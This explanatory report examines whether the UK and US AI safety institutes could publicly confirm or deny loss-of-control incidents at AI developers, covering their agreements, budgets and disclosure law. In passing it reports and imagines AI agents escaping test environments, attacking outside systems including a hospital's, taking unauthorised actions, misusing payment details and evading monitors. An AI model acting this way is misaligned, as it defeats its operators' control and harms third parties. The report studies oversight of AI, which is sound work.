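# Can government AI safety institutes confirm or deny loss-of-control incidents inside AI companies?

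## The two institutes and what it takes to verify an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are their governments' main offices for testing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They often test models before the developers release them. If a model did something alarming inside a company, outsiders would most naturally turn to these institutes for an independent account.

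In a loss-of-control event, an AI system takes consequential actions that its operators have not authorised and fail to prevent or promptly stop. The event is internal if it arises in the developer's own training, testing or everyday use rather than in a product on sale. In a typical case, an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own with tools such as a browser or a command line) gets out of a closed test environment and breaks into computers elsewhere.

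A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 distinguishes passive from active loss of control. Passive loss of control occurs when people stop overseeing a system properly, perhaps because it makes decisions too fast to follow or because they trust it too much. Active loss of control occurs when the system itself undermines human control, either because someone designed it to or because its behaviour conflicts with what its makers intended. RAND Europe, which the UK government had commissioned to study the subject, advised governments in July 2025 to agree on a shared definition with developers. Without one, two careful examiners could read the same logs and disagree about whether the operators had lost control.

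According to the same briefing, experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. Six months later, at a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte referred to "the loss of control at OpenAI", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides machine-learning tools.

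Obernolte was relying on OpenAI's own disclosure. A developer holds most of the evidence about an internal incident and has a lot to lose by publishing it, so a legislator deciding whether to require incident reports will want to know about the events that companies kept quiet. A forecaster needs only a public source that can settle a question such as "Will an AI developer lose control of a model in internal use before 2028?" as Yes or No under stated criteria. If only the developer can supply that source, the answer depends on the developer's candour as much as on its control of its models. Companies have disclosed quite a lot, and TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* lists disclosures in 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. An outside verifier would matter most for any incidents missing from that list.

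### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the launch made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. The institute still covers loss of control. Kyle's letter also raised the possibility of risks from the models themselves, and the institute has research teams on control and alignment (keeping AI systems to their operators' intentions).

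Most official sources place the institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). An undated UK government web page, *AI Security Institute*, places it in the Cabinet Office, which may reflect a later transfer. In either case, it is a unit of central government under ministers, with no statute of its own. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) states that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises an additional £120 million but does not state over how many years.

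The UK institute has no power to compel companies to cooperate. In a 2023 document on the UK Parliament's website, the government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation". In January 2025 a different government said it intended to make the institute a statutory body, but a year later the House of Lords Library found that ministers had published no AI safety bill. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still defending voluntary testing in August 2026, though he declined to rule out legislation.

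The next month, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with UK testers until American testing was complete. Testing resumed by 12 October after talks between London and the White House, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Under a voluntary arrangement, UK testers can lose access to the models at a foreign president's request, so they are in no position to demand a company's incident logs.

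### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body also dates from 2023 and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* traces the body to President Biden's executive order on AI that year. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and shifted its mandate towards national security and foreign AI. By the autumn of 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

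The center's current mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, tasks it with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Neither the mission statement nor the descriptions of team activities in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* list investigating incidents at American developers. The teams are small, and none was hiring at the end of September 2026.

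The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. A month later, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

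Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. The UK institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but Transformer says it has more influence across its own government.

### Comparing the budgets

Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets differ. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer reported in July that the UK institute receives almost six times CAISI's funding.

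Transformer and the Associated Press differ mostly because they count different amounts for the American institute. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, that consists of $10 million that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026, plus half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, and at that rate the British institute's £66 million is about $89 million. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's "almost six times". It is 8.9 times the $10 million appropriation alone, which would make the American budget nearer to a ninth of the British one than an eighth. The Associated Press does not state the sterling figure or exchange rate behind its comparison,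 but one-eighth would fit a British budget of about $80 million.

The loan covered fiscal years that ended on 30 September 2026, so $10 million is the better estimate of CAISI's regular income, while $15 million better reflects the money it had available in the year before that date. Obernolte thinks the center will need closer to $100 million a year. More money would pay for more testers and computing power, but Transformer doubts that even British levels of funding would give the center the authority its job requires.

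### Model access and record access

Model access means being able to run or query a model, sometimes with its safeguards reduced. Record access means being able to find out what happened in a particular event from logs, transcripts, security data and the staff involved.

Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, used flight booking in the Associated Press article to explain why testers must look at every step an agent took: a final check may show a correct booking and miss a huge mistake made along the way. Suppose a company's agent, while booking an employee's flight, paid with a card number it had found in another employee's files and carried on after somebody tried to stop it. An institute with model access could have the same model book a thousand flights in a simulated office. If the model used someone else's card in thirty of them, the institute would learn about the model's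 tendencies, but not what happened at the company. For that it would need the transcript of the session, the payment log and an account from the person who tried to stop the agent. With those, it probably wouldn't need access to the model.

The two institutes describe in public almost no access beyond access to models. The nearest thing to an exception is the UK institute's statement that its collaborations give it "privileged access to [companies'] development approaches", which goes beyond querying a finished model. But an institute can know how a company trains its models without seeing what one of them did on a particular occasion.

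### Four conditions for a confirmation

To publicly confirm an incident, an institute must learn of it, be able to check it, have permission to speak, and choose to speak.

Institutes can find it hard to learn that an incident has happened. In March 2026 a parliamentary question asked what mechanisms gave the UK institute systematic information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure. The minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* by describing collaboration with developers and the information-sharing that follows from it, but he named no reporting channel. The question was about infrastructure rather than incidents inside AI companies, but he would presumably have mentioned a general reporting system if there were one. In October he announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious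 incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans put no obligation on AI developers, and that any reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services harmed by an incident.

To verify an incident, both institutes need access to the company's records, which requires the company's consent. If an institute hears a rumour or a worried employee approaches it, it has only an allegation until the developer shares its logs. The British government seems to think investigation needs a new body. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents".

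An institute may not be allowed to publish what it finds, either because the company shared its records in confidence or because the institute's own government wants silence. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told the American center to stop publishing its model assessments, although it continued testing models internally.

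An institute that knows about an incident, has verified it and is allowed to speak publicly may still choose not to. Its access depends on goodwill, and a developer that dislikes a public statement can withhold its next model. But people will trust an institute's reassurances less if it never publishes anything awkward. Outsiders can't easily predict how an institute would weigh these concerns.

Each condition depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. For illustration, an institute with an even chance at each of the four steps would publicly confirm one event in sixteen. The real odds surely differ from step to step and between the two countries.

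### Denials and other public statements

A denial, in the strict sense, is a public statement that the body examined the relevant records and found no such event. It must meet the same conditions as a confirmation but requires much more evidence. One good set of logs can establish that a loss-of-control event happened, but to rule one out, the body must have checked every place where one could have happened: training runs, test environments, the agents that engineers use for daily work, and models that the company never submitted for testing. Some of those places are outside the company. TechRadar reports that in several of the 2026 cases an Israeli testing firm, Irregular, was evaluating the agents at the time, so a contractor may have held part of the evidence. The records must also be complete, and an agent capable of evading its monitors may leave gaps in the logs that would have recorded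 the event.

An institute could make a narrower denial. For example, it could state that it had read the full logs of one training run from March to May and found no unauthorised connections. That statement could be true and useful, but it would not rule out incidents elsewhere in the company.

Statements confirming that an incident happened differ mainly in their timing. A first confirmation is a public, attributable statement that an event happened, made before the developer has disclosed it. Corroboration comes after a disclosure and supports the developer's account with the institute's own checks. Corroboration is easier to obtain because the company has already told the institute that there is something to look at and has less left to keep secret. An institute that only repeated a disclosure, as Obernolte's remark about OpenAI did, would not be corroborating it, because it would add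 its name to the company's account without adding any evidence.

A refusal to comment belongs in none of these categories. An official who says "we do not discuss individual companies" has not claimed to have examined anything. An institute with a policy of not commenting would give that answer whether it had found an incident, had looked and found nothing, or had never heard of one.

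## What the UK agreements and disclosure rules allow the institute to say

The British government has published three memoranda of understanding (MoUs) with frontier AI developers. An MoU is a written statement of intended cooperation that usually has no legal force. The three are DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025). The institute also has a research MoU with Google DeepMind and a 2026 partnership with Microsoft, but only the announcements of those two seem to be public. None of these texts mentions incidents or what the institute may say in public about a developer.

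### What the agreements cover

All three government MoUs are mainly about economic growth and public services. Only one clause in the Anthropic MoU covers the institute, and under it the two sides will continue their research into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The MoU has no provision on access to models. The only company data it mentions is Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models and would not show what an agent did in an internal test.

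The OpenAI MoU's section on exchanging technical information lists only what the cooperation "may include". One possibility is a new information-sharing programme between the company and the institute. The MoU does not specify what the programme would share, so it could include incident reports if both sides wanted it to.

Google DeepMind made the firmest commitments. It agreed to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more information about, among other things, "emerging security risks". An agent that broke out of a test environment would ordinarily count as a security risk, so the company could report one under that heading. But nothing obliges it to do so, and the MoU sets no deadline and names no recipient. The general terms also bar the parties from processing personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. Incident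 logs tend to contain employees' names and messages, so sharing them would probably require legal work first.

The research MoU came on the same day as the government one. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes it as shared access to data and ideas, and joint publications. The company's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), adds access to proprietary models. One of the research topics is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Developers can use such monitoring to catch misbehaving agents, so the institute's researchers may see some transcripts that show misbehavior. Google DeepMind would presumably choose which ones, and both parties normally have to agree to a joint publication.

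Microsoft's partnership is the vaguest. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* mentions research on evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers the company's British and American agreements together and says they include collaborative testing of its frontier models.

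| Agreement | Access to models | Information sharing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic MoU, February 2025 | No provision | Data on how people use Anthropic's models | No provision |
| OpenAI MoU, July 2025 | No provision | Possible new technical programme | No provision |
| Google DeepMind MoU, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" | Capabilities, real-world impacts, emerging security risks | No provision |
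| Google DeepMind research MoU, December 2025 (announcements only) | Proprietary models, for research | Data and ideas | Joint reports |
| Microsoft partnership, 2026 (announcements only) | Collaborative testing | No terms announced | Microsoft will "share what we learn" |

The three government MoUs are voluntary, and each states that it is not legally binding. They contain no clause on commercial confidentiality, so they do not forbid the institute from confirming an incident, but they also give it no right to find out about one. Any restriction on what the institute says has to come from a separate contract, the general law or the government's own policy.

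### The unpublished access terms

Each government MoU is "without prejudice to" any binding agreements, meaning that it leaves the parties' other contracts unchanged. Lawyers use the phrase routinely, so it does not show that such contracts exist. The dates are better evidence of other agreements. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* reported in January 2025 that the institute had already tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The first MoU came a month later, so the testers' access must have rested on an earlier arrangement. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a September 2026 letter to a Commons committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* quotes the letter as saying that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers".

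In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the "full details of these agreements" were on the government's website, but he was talking about the three MoUs. No access or confidentiality agreement between the institute and a developer appears to be public. Companies seldom give outsiders an unreleased product without a confidentiality agreement, so some probably exist, but outsiders can't tell how strict the terms are or whether they make exceptions for public safety.

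TIME gives the fullest account of how the institute got access to the companies' models. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to let the government test their models before release, and officials then had to work out what the companies had promised. The officials asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but gave way when the companies refused. The officials also worried that the companies would watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. The companies eventually agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified information into the models.

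The two sides negotiated over logs of the government's activity. TIME reports no matching term that would let the institute read a company's own records.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls for regular technical discussions with a developer's staff about the developer's safeguards and internal evaluation results. An engineer in such a meeting might well mention that the model had escaped its test environment the week before. The institute would then know about an incident it hadn't checked, and it would hold that information under terms the public can't read.

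Ministers acknowledged from the start, in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that developers had no clear channels for sharing information with government. They suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" and might support a process for companies to disclose information to public-safety bodies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed statutory powers to access models and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British rules, although ministers had by then proposed some reporting requirements.

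### The institute's publication policy

In its paper on its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it aimed to publish "a select portion of our evaluation results". It would withhold proprietary, sensitive or national-security information and keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming of the tests. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung repeated in November 2024 that the institute could not release all its results, and added that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

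These statements are about test results. The institute does not seem to have published a policy on handling information about a developer's conduct. If it used the same three categories, it could withhold almost any incident report, because a company's internal logs are proprietary and an agent's cyber-attack could easily raise national security concerns. The institute is also unlikely to declare that a company has had no incidents, since it will not call even a single model safe after weeks of testing.

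The institute has kept quiet about good news as well as bad. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that the institute gave the five models colour names such as red and purple in its first results, published in May 2024, so readers could not tell who had made them. TIME learned from three people with knowledge of the matter that the institute had also tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks, a result the institute had not published.

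Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, gave TIME one reason for caution: "We want to preserve our relationships with labs." He thought this was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system.

Institute staff work in groups with named members and see company information only if they need it. They use one code name for each main developer and another for each pre-deployment test. However, the institute's findings do circulate within government. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, they inform daily work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Officials in several departments, or in another country, could therefore know of an incident that the institute would not discuss in public.

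The institute has been more open about its own testing. In August 2026 it named the Anthropic and OpenAI models that had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber evaluations, as The Indian Express reported. It had produced that evidence itself, without relying on a company's logs.

### The "running commentary" answer

The government's best-known statement on the subject is its reply to a written parliamentary question. A parliamentarian asked on 2 January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute access to their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3.

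Narayan replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", or on which models it had access to, "due to commercial and security sensitivities". He also wrote that the institute aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow.

Narayan declined to answer a question about four companies, though four words would have been enough. He did not deny that the institute had access. It is reasonable to expect the same reply to a question about an incident, because a company would normally mind the disclosure of a security failure much more than that of a routine test. But this is an inference, since nobody asked him about incidents and he did not mention them.

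Officials have also set aside their refusal to comment when they wanted to. In a letter of September 2026, De Zoete confirmed that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and passed on Anthropic's statement that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In January he had refused to comment on tests that were still in progress, as this one was.

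Both men spoke after reports that American developers had shut the institute out, so they had an interest in showing that it still had access. Neither disclosure would have harmed the company concerned. Narayan did not name all the models under test, so a model's absence from his announcement did not mean that the institute lacked access to it. The January answer does not legally bind ministers. It is best understood as a default that they can waive, and they have so far done so to disclose facts that suited them.

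### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask a public authority whether it holds particular recorded information and, if it does, to receive it. The institute is part of a government department, so the Act applies to it. The authority normally has twenty working days to reply, but can take longer when it has to weigh the public interest. Several exemptions would be relevant to a request about an incident.

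Section 41 exempts information that the authority obtained from someone else, if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its disclosure. A company's incident logs fit this description well. Even without a written contract, English law can impose a duty of confidence on anyone who receives information they ought to recognise as confidential. The exemption is absolute, so the authority does not apply the Act's usual public-interest test. The public interest still matters indirectly, because a court may excuse a breach of confidence that exposes a serious danger.

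The institute's own test results are harder to bring under section 41, because the institute created them. This is also true of the access agreements, but for a different reason. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's dealings with Ryanair, the Information Tribunal held that a concluded contract is generally not information that one party "obtained" from the other, so a department that wanted to withhold an access agreement would probably have to rely on a different exemption.

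The most likely exemption is section 43, which protects trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to damage someone's commercial interests. The authority must weigh the damage against the public interest in disclosure. A developer could argue that it would lose customers if news of an incident got out, and a requester could answer that the public has a strong interest in knowing whether a company can control its models. The requester might well obtain some of the documents.

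Section 24 applies where an exemption is needed to safeguard national security. It too involves a public-interest test, but a minister can sign a certificate that serves as conclusive evidence of the need, subject to appeal. Section 23 is stricter. It exempts information that comes from or relates to the security and intelligence agencies, with no public-interest test. These agencies include GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, whose National Cyber Security Centre would be a natural partner for the institute after an AI-driven cyber-attack. If the centre had helped analyse an incident, section 23 could cover much of the file.

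Each of these exemptions also lets an authority refuse to say whether it holds the information, a response known as "neither confirm nor deny". Suppose someone requested "all correspondence in which Company X reported that an agent had left its test environment". If the department replied that it held such correspondence but that the contents were confidential, it would have confirmed the incident. It can avoid this by neither confirming nor denying that it holds any, so long as it gives the same reply when it holds none.

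The department might instead reply that it holds no such information. That would be the closest the Act can come to producing a denial, but it would mean only that officials had searched their own files and found no record. The incident could still have happened, because the company may never have told them, or an engineer may have mentioned it in a call that nobody wrote up.

At least one request has been made in this area, though it concerned the OpenAI MoU and not the institute's access. A consultancy called Valliance asked what the MoU had led to, and the department replied that it had "not undertaken any trials" under it, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). Officials gave this answer even though it was mildly embarrassing for the government, but it concerned their own activity and revealed no company's secrets. No request for the institute's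 access agreements appears to have led to a published ruling, so any account of how the exemptions would apply to those agreements, or to an incident, is an untested reading of the Act.

### A journalist asks about an undisclosed event

Suppose that in February an AI agent at a developer copied internal files to an outside server. The company stopped the agent after a day and told only the institute's testers, on a technical call. In April a journalist hears a rumour and asks the institute whether it knows about the incident.

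The press officer may not know. The need-to-know groups and code names are documented, so it is fair to infer that the press office is not on every list. The journalist will most likely get some version of Narayan's January answer, though this is also an inference because no published policy covers questions about incidents.

The institute could ask the company for permission to confirm the story. Consent would remove the confidentiality problem and most of the commercial objection. But a company willing to let the news out would probably prefer to announce it itself, and the institute could then at most corroborate the announcement. To be the first to confirm an incident, the institute would therefore usually have to speak without the company's consent.

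Nothing in the published documents forbids the institute from telling a journalist about a loss-of-control incident, but the unpublished ones may. A public-interest defence might protect the institute in court, though a judge could well ask why it hadn't gone to the police or a regulator instead.

If the journalist then files a freedom of information request, the department will have until about May to reply, and it will probably neither confirm nor deny. A complaint to the Information Commissioner and an appeal to a tribunal could take many more months. An MP could also submit a written question. Ministers must be truthful with Parliament, so a false denial would be dangerous for them in a way that a refusal to comment would not.

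A select committee could ask for a private briefing, but that can also be slow. In a letter dated 7 September 2026 on the UK Parliament's website, the Business and Trade Committee complained to de Zoete that a July request for a meeting had not been confirmed until that week. Even if the committee learned of the February event in such a meeting, it might have to keep that private.

If the company never told the institute about the incident, the journalist could get the same replies. The press officer might also say that the institute was "not aware of any such event". That would be true, and more useful than a refusal to comment, but it would not be a denial that the event happened.

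## What the US agreements and disclosure law allow the center to say

CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST has announced all five, but no original or renegotiated text appears to be public. Outsiders know the agreements only from short announcements and press coverage, so they must rely mostly on general federal law to work out how freely the center can discuss an incident.

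### The testing agreements

In August 2024 the center signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST, the agreements gave the center access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The center and the companies were also to study how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the center and its British counterpart planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

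The agreements with the other three companies followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on still-unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards.

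The center had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. NIST's only explanation is that the new terms reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. If the original agreements had a clause on incidents, outsiders can't tell whether the new ones kept it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as all the major American frontier labs, which leaves out Meta, one of the companies that disclosed an incident in 2026.

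NIST says the May agreements "support information-sharing" for two purposes: voluntary product improvements, and a clear government understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. A company that wanted to report an escaped agent could probably do so under either purpose. But the announcement mentions no duty to report incidents and no right for the center to ask for logs.

Information that reaches the center may be shared more widely than it would be in Britain. Evaluators from across the government can take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that the center convenes. When the group started in November 2024, it had members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings,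 where secrecy rules are much stricter than those for ordinary business information.

An executive order of June 2026 added another voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this access comes with confidentiality and intellectual property protections. The order states that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,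 so its confidentiality terms were as hard to check as those of the company agreements.

### The consortium agreement

The closest public text to the US agreements is a contract written for a different purpose, membership in a research consortium. NIST set up the consortium, now called the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, in 2023 and published an evaluation copy of the contract. It is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which federal laboratories use for joint work with companies. NIST sent existing members an amended version in 2026.

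The consortium develops measurement methods, documentation templates and draft standards. Members do not submit unreleased models to it for testing, and in the wording it gives members for public use, NIST states that it "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". The consortium agreement therefore does not govern the center's tests of models from OpenAI or anyone else, but it gives some idea of what NIST considers normal when it works with companies.

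NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that the amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to a single approved paragraph. Members may also repost NIST's own announcements, but NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against those who go further. Because the clause covers only statements about the consortium, it would not stop a member from announcing that one of its own agents had escaped. The FAQ describes no similar limit on what NIST may say about a member.

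Consortium members must also submit op-eds for review before publication, and consortium staff clear the drafts with NIST's public affairs office. In other federal research agreements, each side reviews the other's drafts. For example, the National Institutes of Health's model cooperative research and development agreement gives the other party 30 days to check a manuscript for confidential information. If the testing agreements have a similar clause, a developer would see the center's draft report and could ask for cuts. A right to remove trade secrets would still be much narrower than a right to stop the report, and outsiders don't know whether the developers have either right.

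The wording of a CRADA matters less for confidential information and disclosure required by law, because Congress has set rules that the parties cannot change. A federal agency cannot avoid a court order or the Freedom of Information Act by promising a company secrecy. The promise still helps to show that the company's information was confidential.

### Federal protection of company information

The federal technology transfer statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, treats information a company provides differently from information the joint research produces. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information it obtained from a company under a CRADA. This prohibition has no time limit or public-interest exception.

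Research results come under a looser rule. If a result would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information had it come from the company, the laboratory's director may, but does not have to, protect it for up to five years, including from freedom of information requests. So if the center's testers find that a model breaks out of a simulated network, the statute lets the center publish that finding, although its agreement with the company might not allow it.

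All this applies only if the testing agreements are CRADAs. NIST called the 2024 agreements "memoranda of understanding" and the 2026 ones "agreements," but the statute defines a CRADA by its terms, whatever its name. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party each contribute staff, services, equipment, intellectual property or other resources to specified research, and the laboratory pays the outside party nothing. A developer that lends a model to government testers seems to fit this definition fairly well, though the center's lawyers might argue that a routine safety test is a service, not research. Without the texts of the agreements, it is hard to say which side would win.

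The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) applies whatever form the agreement takes. Under the Act, a federal employee commits a crime by revealing certain business information learned on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine, and the employee must also lose the job. Besides trade secrets, the Act covers information about a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". An account of how an agent got past a developer's security team would probably count as information about the developer's operations.

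Prosecutions under the Act are rare, but agencies take it seriously because it also limits their official actions. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Act itself but can ask a court to set aside an agency's decision to release information in breach of it. The developer could therefore go to court before the center published anything. This gives American officials less room than British officials to override confidentiality at their own discretion, though a company can always consent to disclosure.

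### Freedom of information and classified material

The US Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to request federal records, much like the British act, and sets the same normal limit of twenty working days for a response. Its Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company no longer has to prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Unlike the British exemption for commercial interests, Exemption 4 has no public-interest test.

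The closest precedent comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American utilities founded an institute that collected candid reports on safety events at their plants. The institute voluntarily gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the understanding that the commission would not release them without the institute's consent. A campaign group sued to obtain them, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) the federal appeals court in Washington let the commission withhold them. The judges reasoned that companies would stop volunteering such reports if the government published them. A developer that told CAISI about an escape in confidence could make the same argument.

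A requester would have two decent replies. One is that AI companies do not customarily keep incidents private. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the large developers were regularly publishing posts about their models' misbehaviour. The developer would answer, probably correctly, that it publishes summaries and keeps the logs private.

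The other reply is that the bare fact of an escape is not "commercial" information. In 2023 the same appeals court held, in a case about suppliers of a drug used in executions, that information does not become commercial merely because releasing it would have commercial consequences. On that reasoning, embarrassment and lost customers would not be enough to keep an incident secret. But the developer would say that its incident report describes how its laboratory runs, just as the nuclear reports described how the plants ran. The requester might get a heavily redacted document that confirmed the event and little else. No court seems to have ruled on records of this kind from an AI company.

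Before the agency releases anything that may fall under Exemption 4, it normally has to notify the company and consider its objections. The company can then sue to stop the release. Even a successful request could take a year or more, and the company would know about it almost from the beginning.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified material. Under Executive Order 13526, the main classification order since 2009, an official with the authority to classify must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm national security. The official may not classify information just to spare an organisation embarrassment. However, courts usually defer to the government on the harm, and an account of how an AI agent broke into a network would also show an adversary how to do it. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worried that the administration's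 national security framing pushes decisions about models towards executive discretion and secrecy.

American agencies, like British ones, can also refuse to confirm or deny that they hold a record. Americans call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA used to raise a Soviet submarine. A request for "any record of Company X reporting a sandbox escape" could easily lead the center to give this response.

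Classifying the center's report would not normally prevent the developer from disclosing the incident. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and the developer learned about the incident from its own systems. The developer might have to leave out anything its staff learned in a classified test.

### An unreleased model escapes a company's test environment

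Suppose that in March the center's testers run an unreleased model 200 times in a simulated network. In 12 of the runs, it gets out by exploiting the server it downloads software from. When a tester mentions this on a call with the developer, an engineer there replies that the model did the same thing in the company's own test environment two weeks earlier and reached a hospital's computers before anyone noticed.

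The 12 escapes come from the center's own research, but it knows about the hospital incident only from the engineer. It has seen no logs and could not yet confirm the incident publicly even if it were free to speak.

#### Who may be told inside government

The testers can certainly tell their superiors, up to the head of NIST, and probably the evaluators from other agencies working on the same model. Agencies generally read the Trade Secrets Act as letting them share company information with colleagues elsewhere in government who need it for their work. The FBI, which investigates computer intrusions, would have an obvious need if the model had broken into a hospital. The NSA might want to know too, since its director decides which models the June order covers. The testing agreement could be stricter than the Act and limit the information to named agencies. If the discussion took place in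 a classified setting, each recipient would also need a clearance.

The same Act binds every federal employee who receives the information. Twenty people in five agencies might know about the hospital by April, and the Act would bar all of them from telling a reporter.

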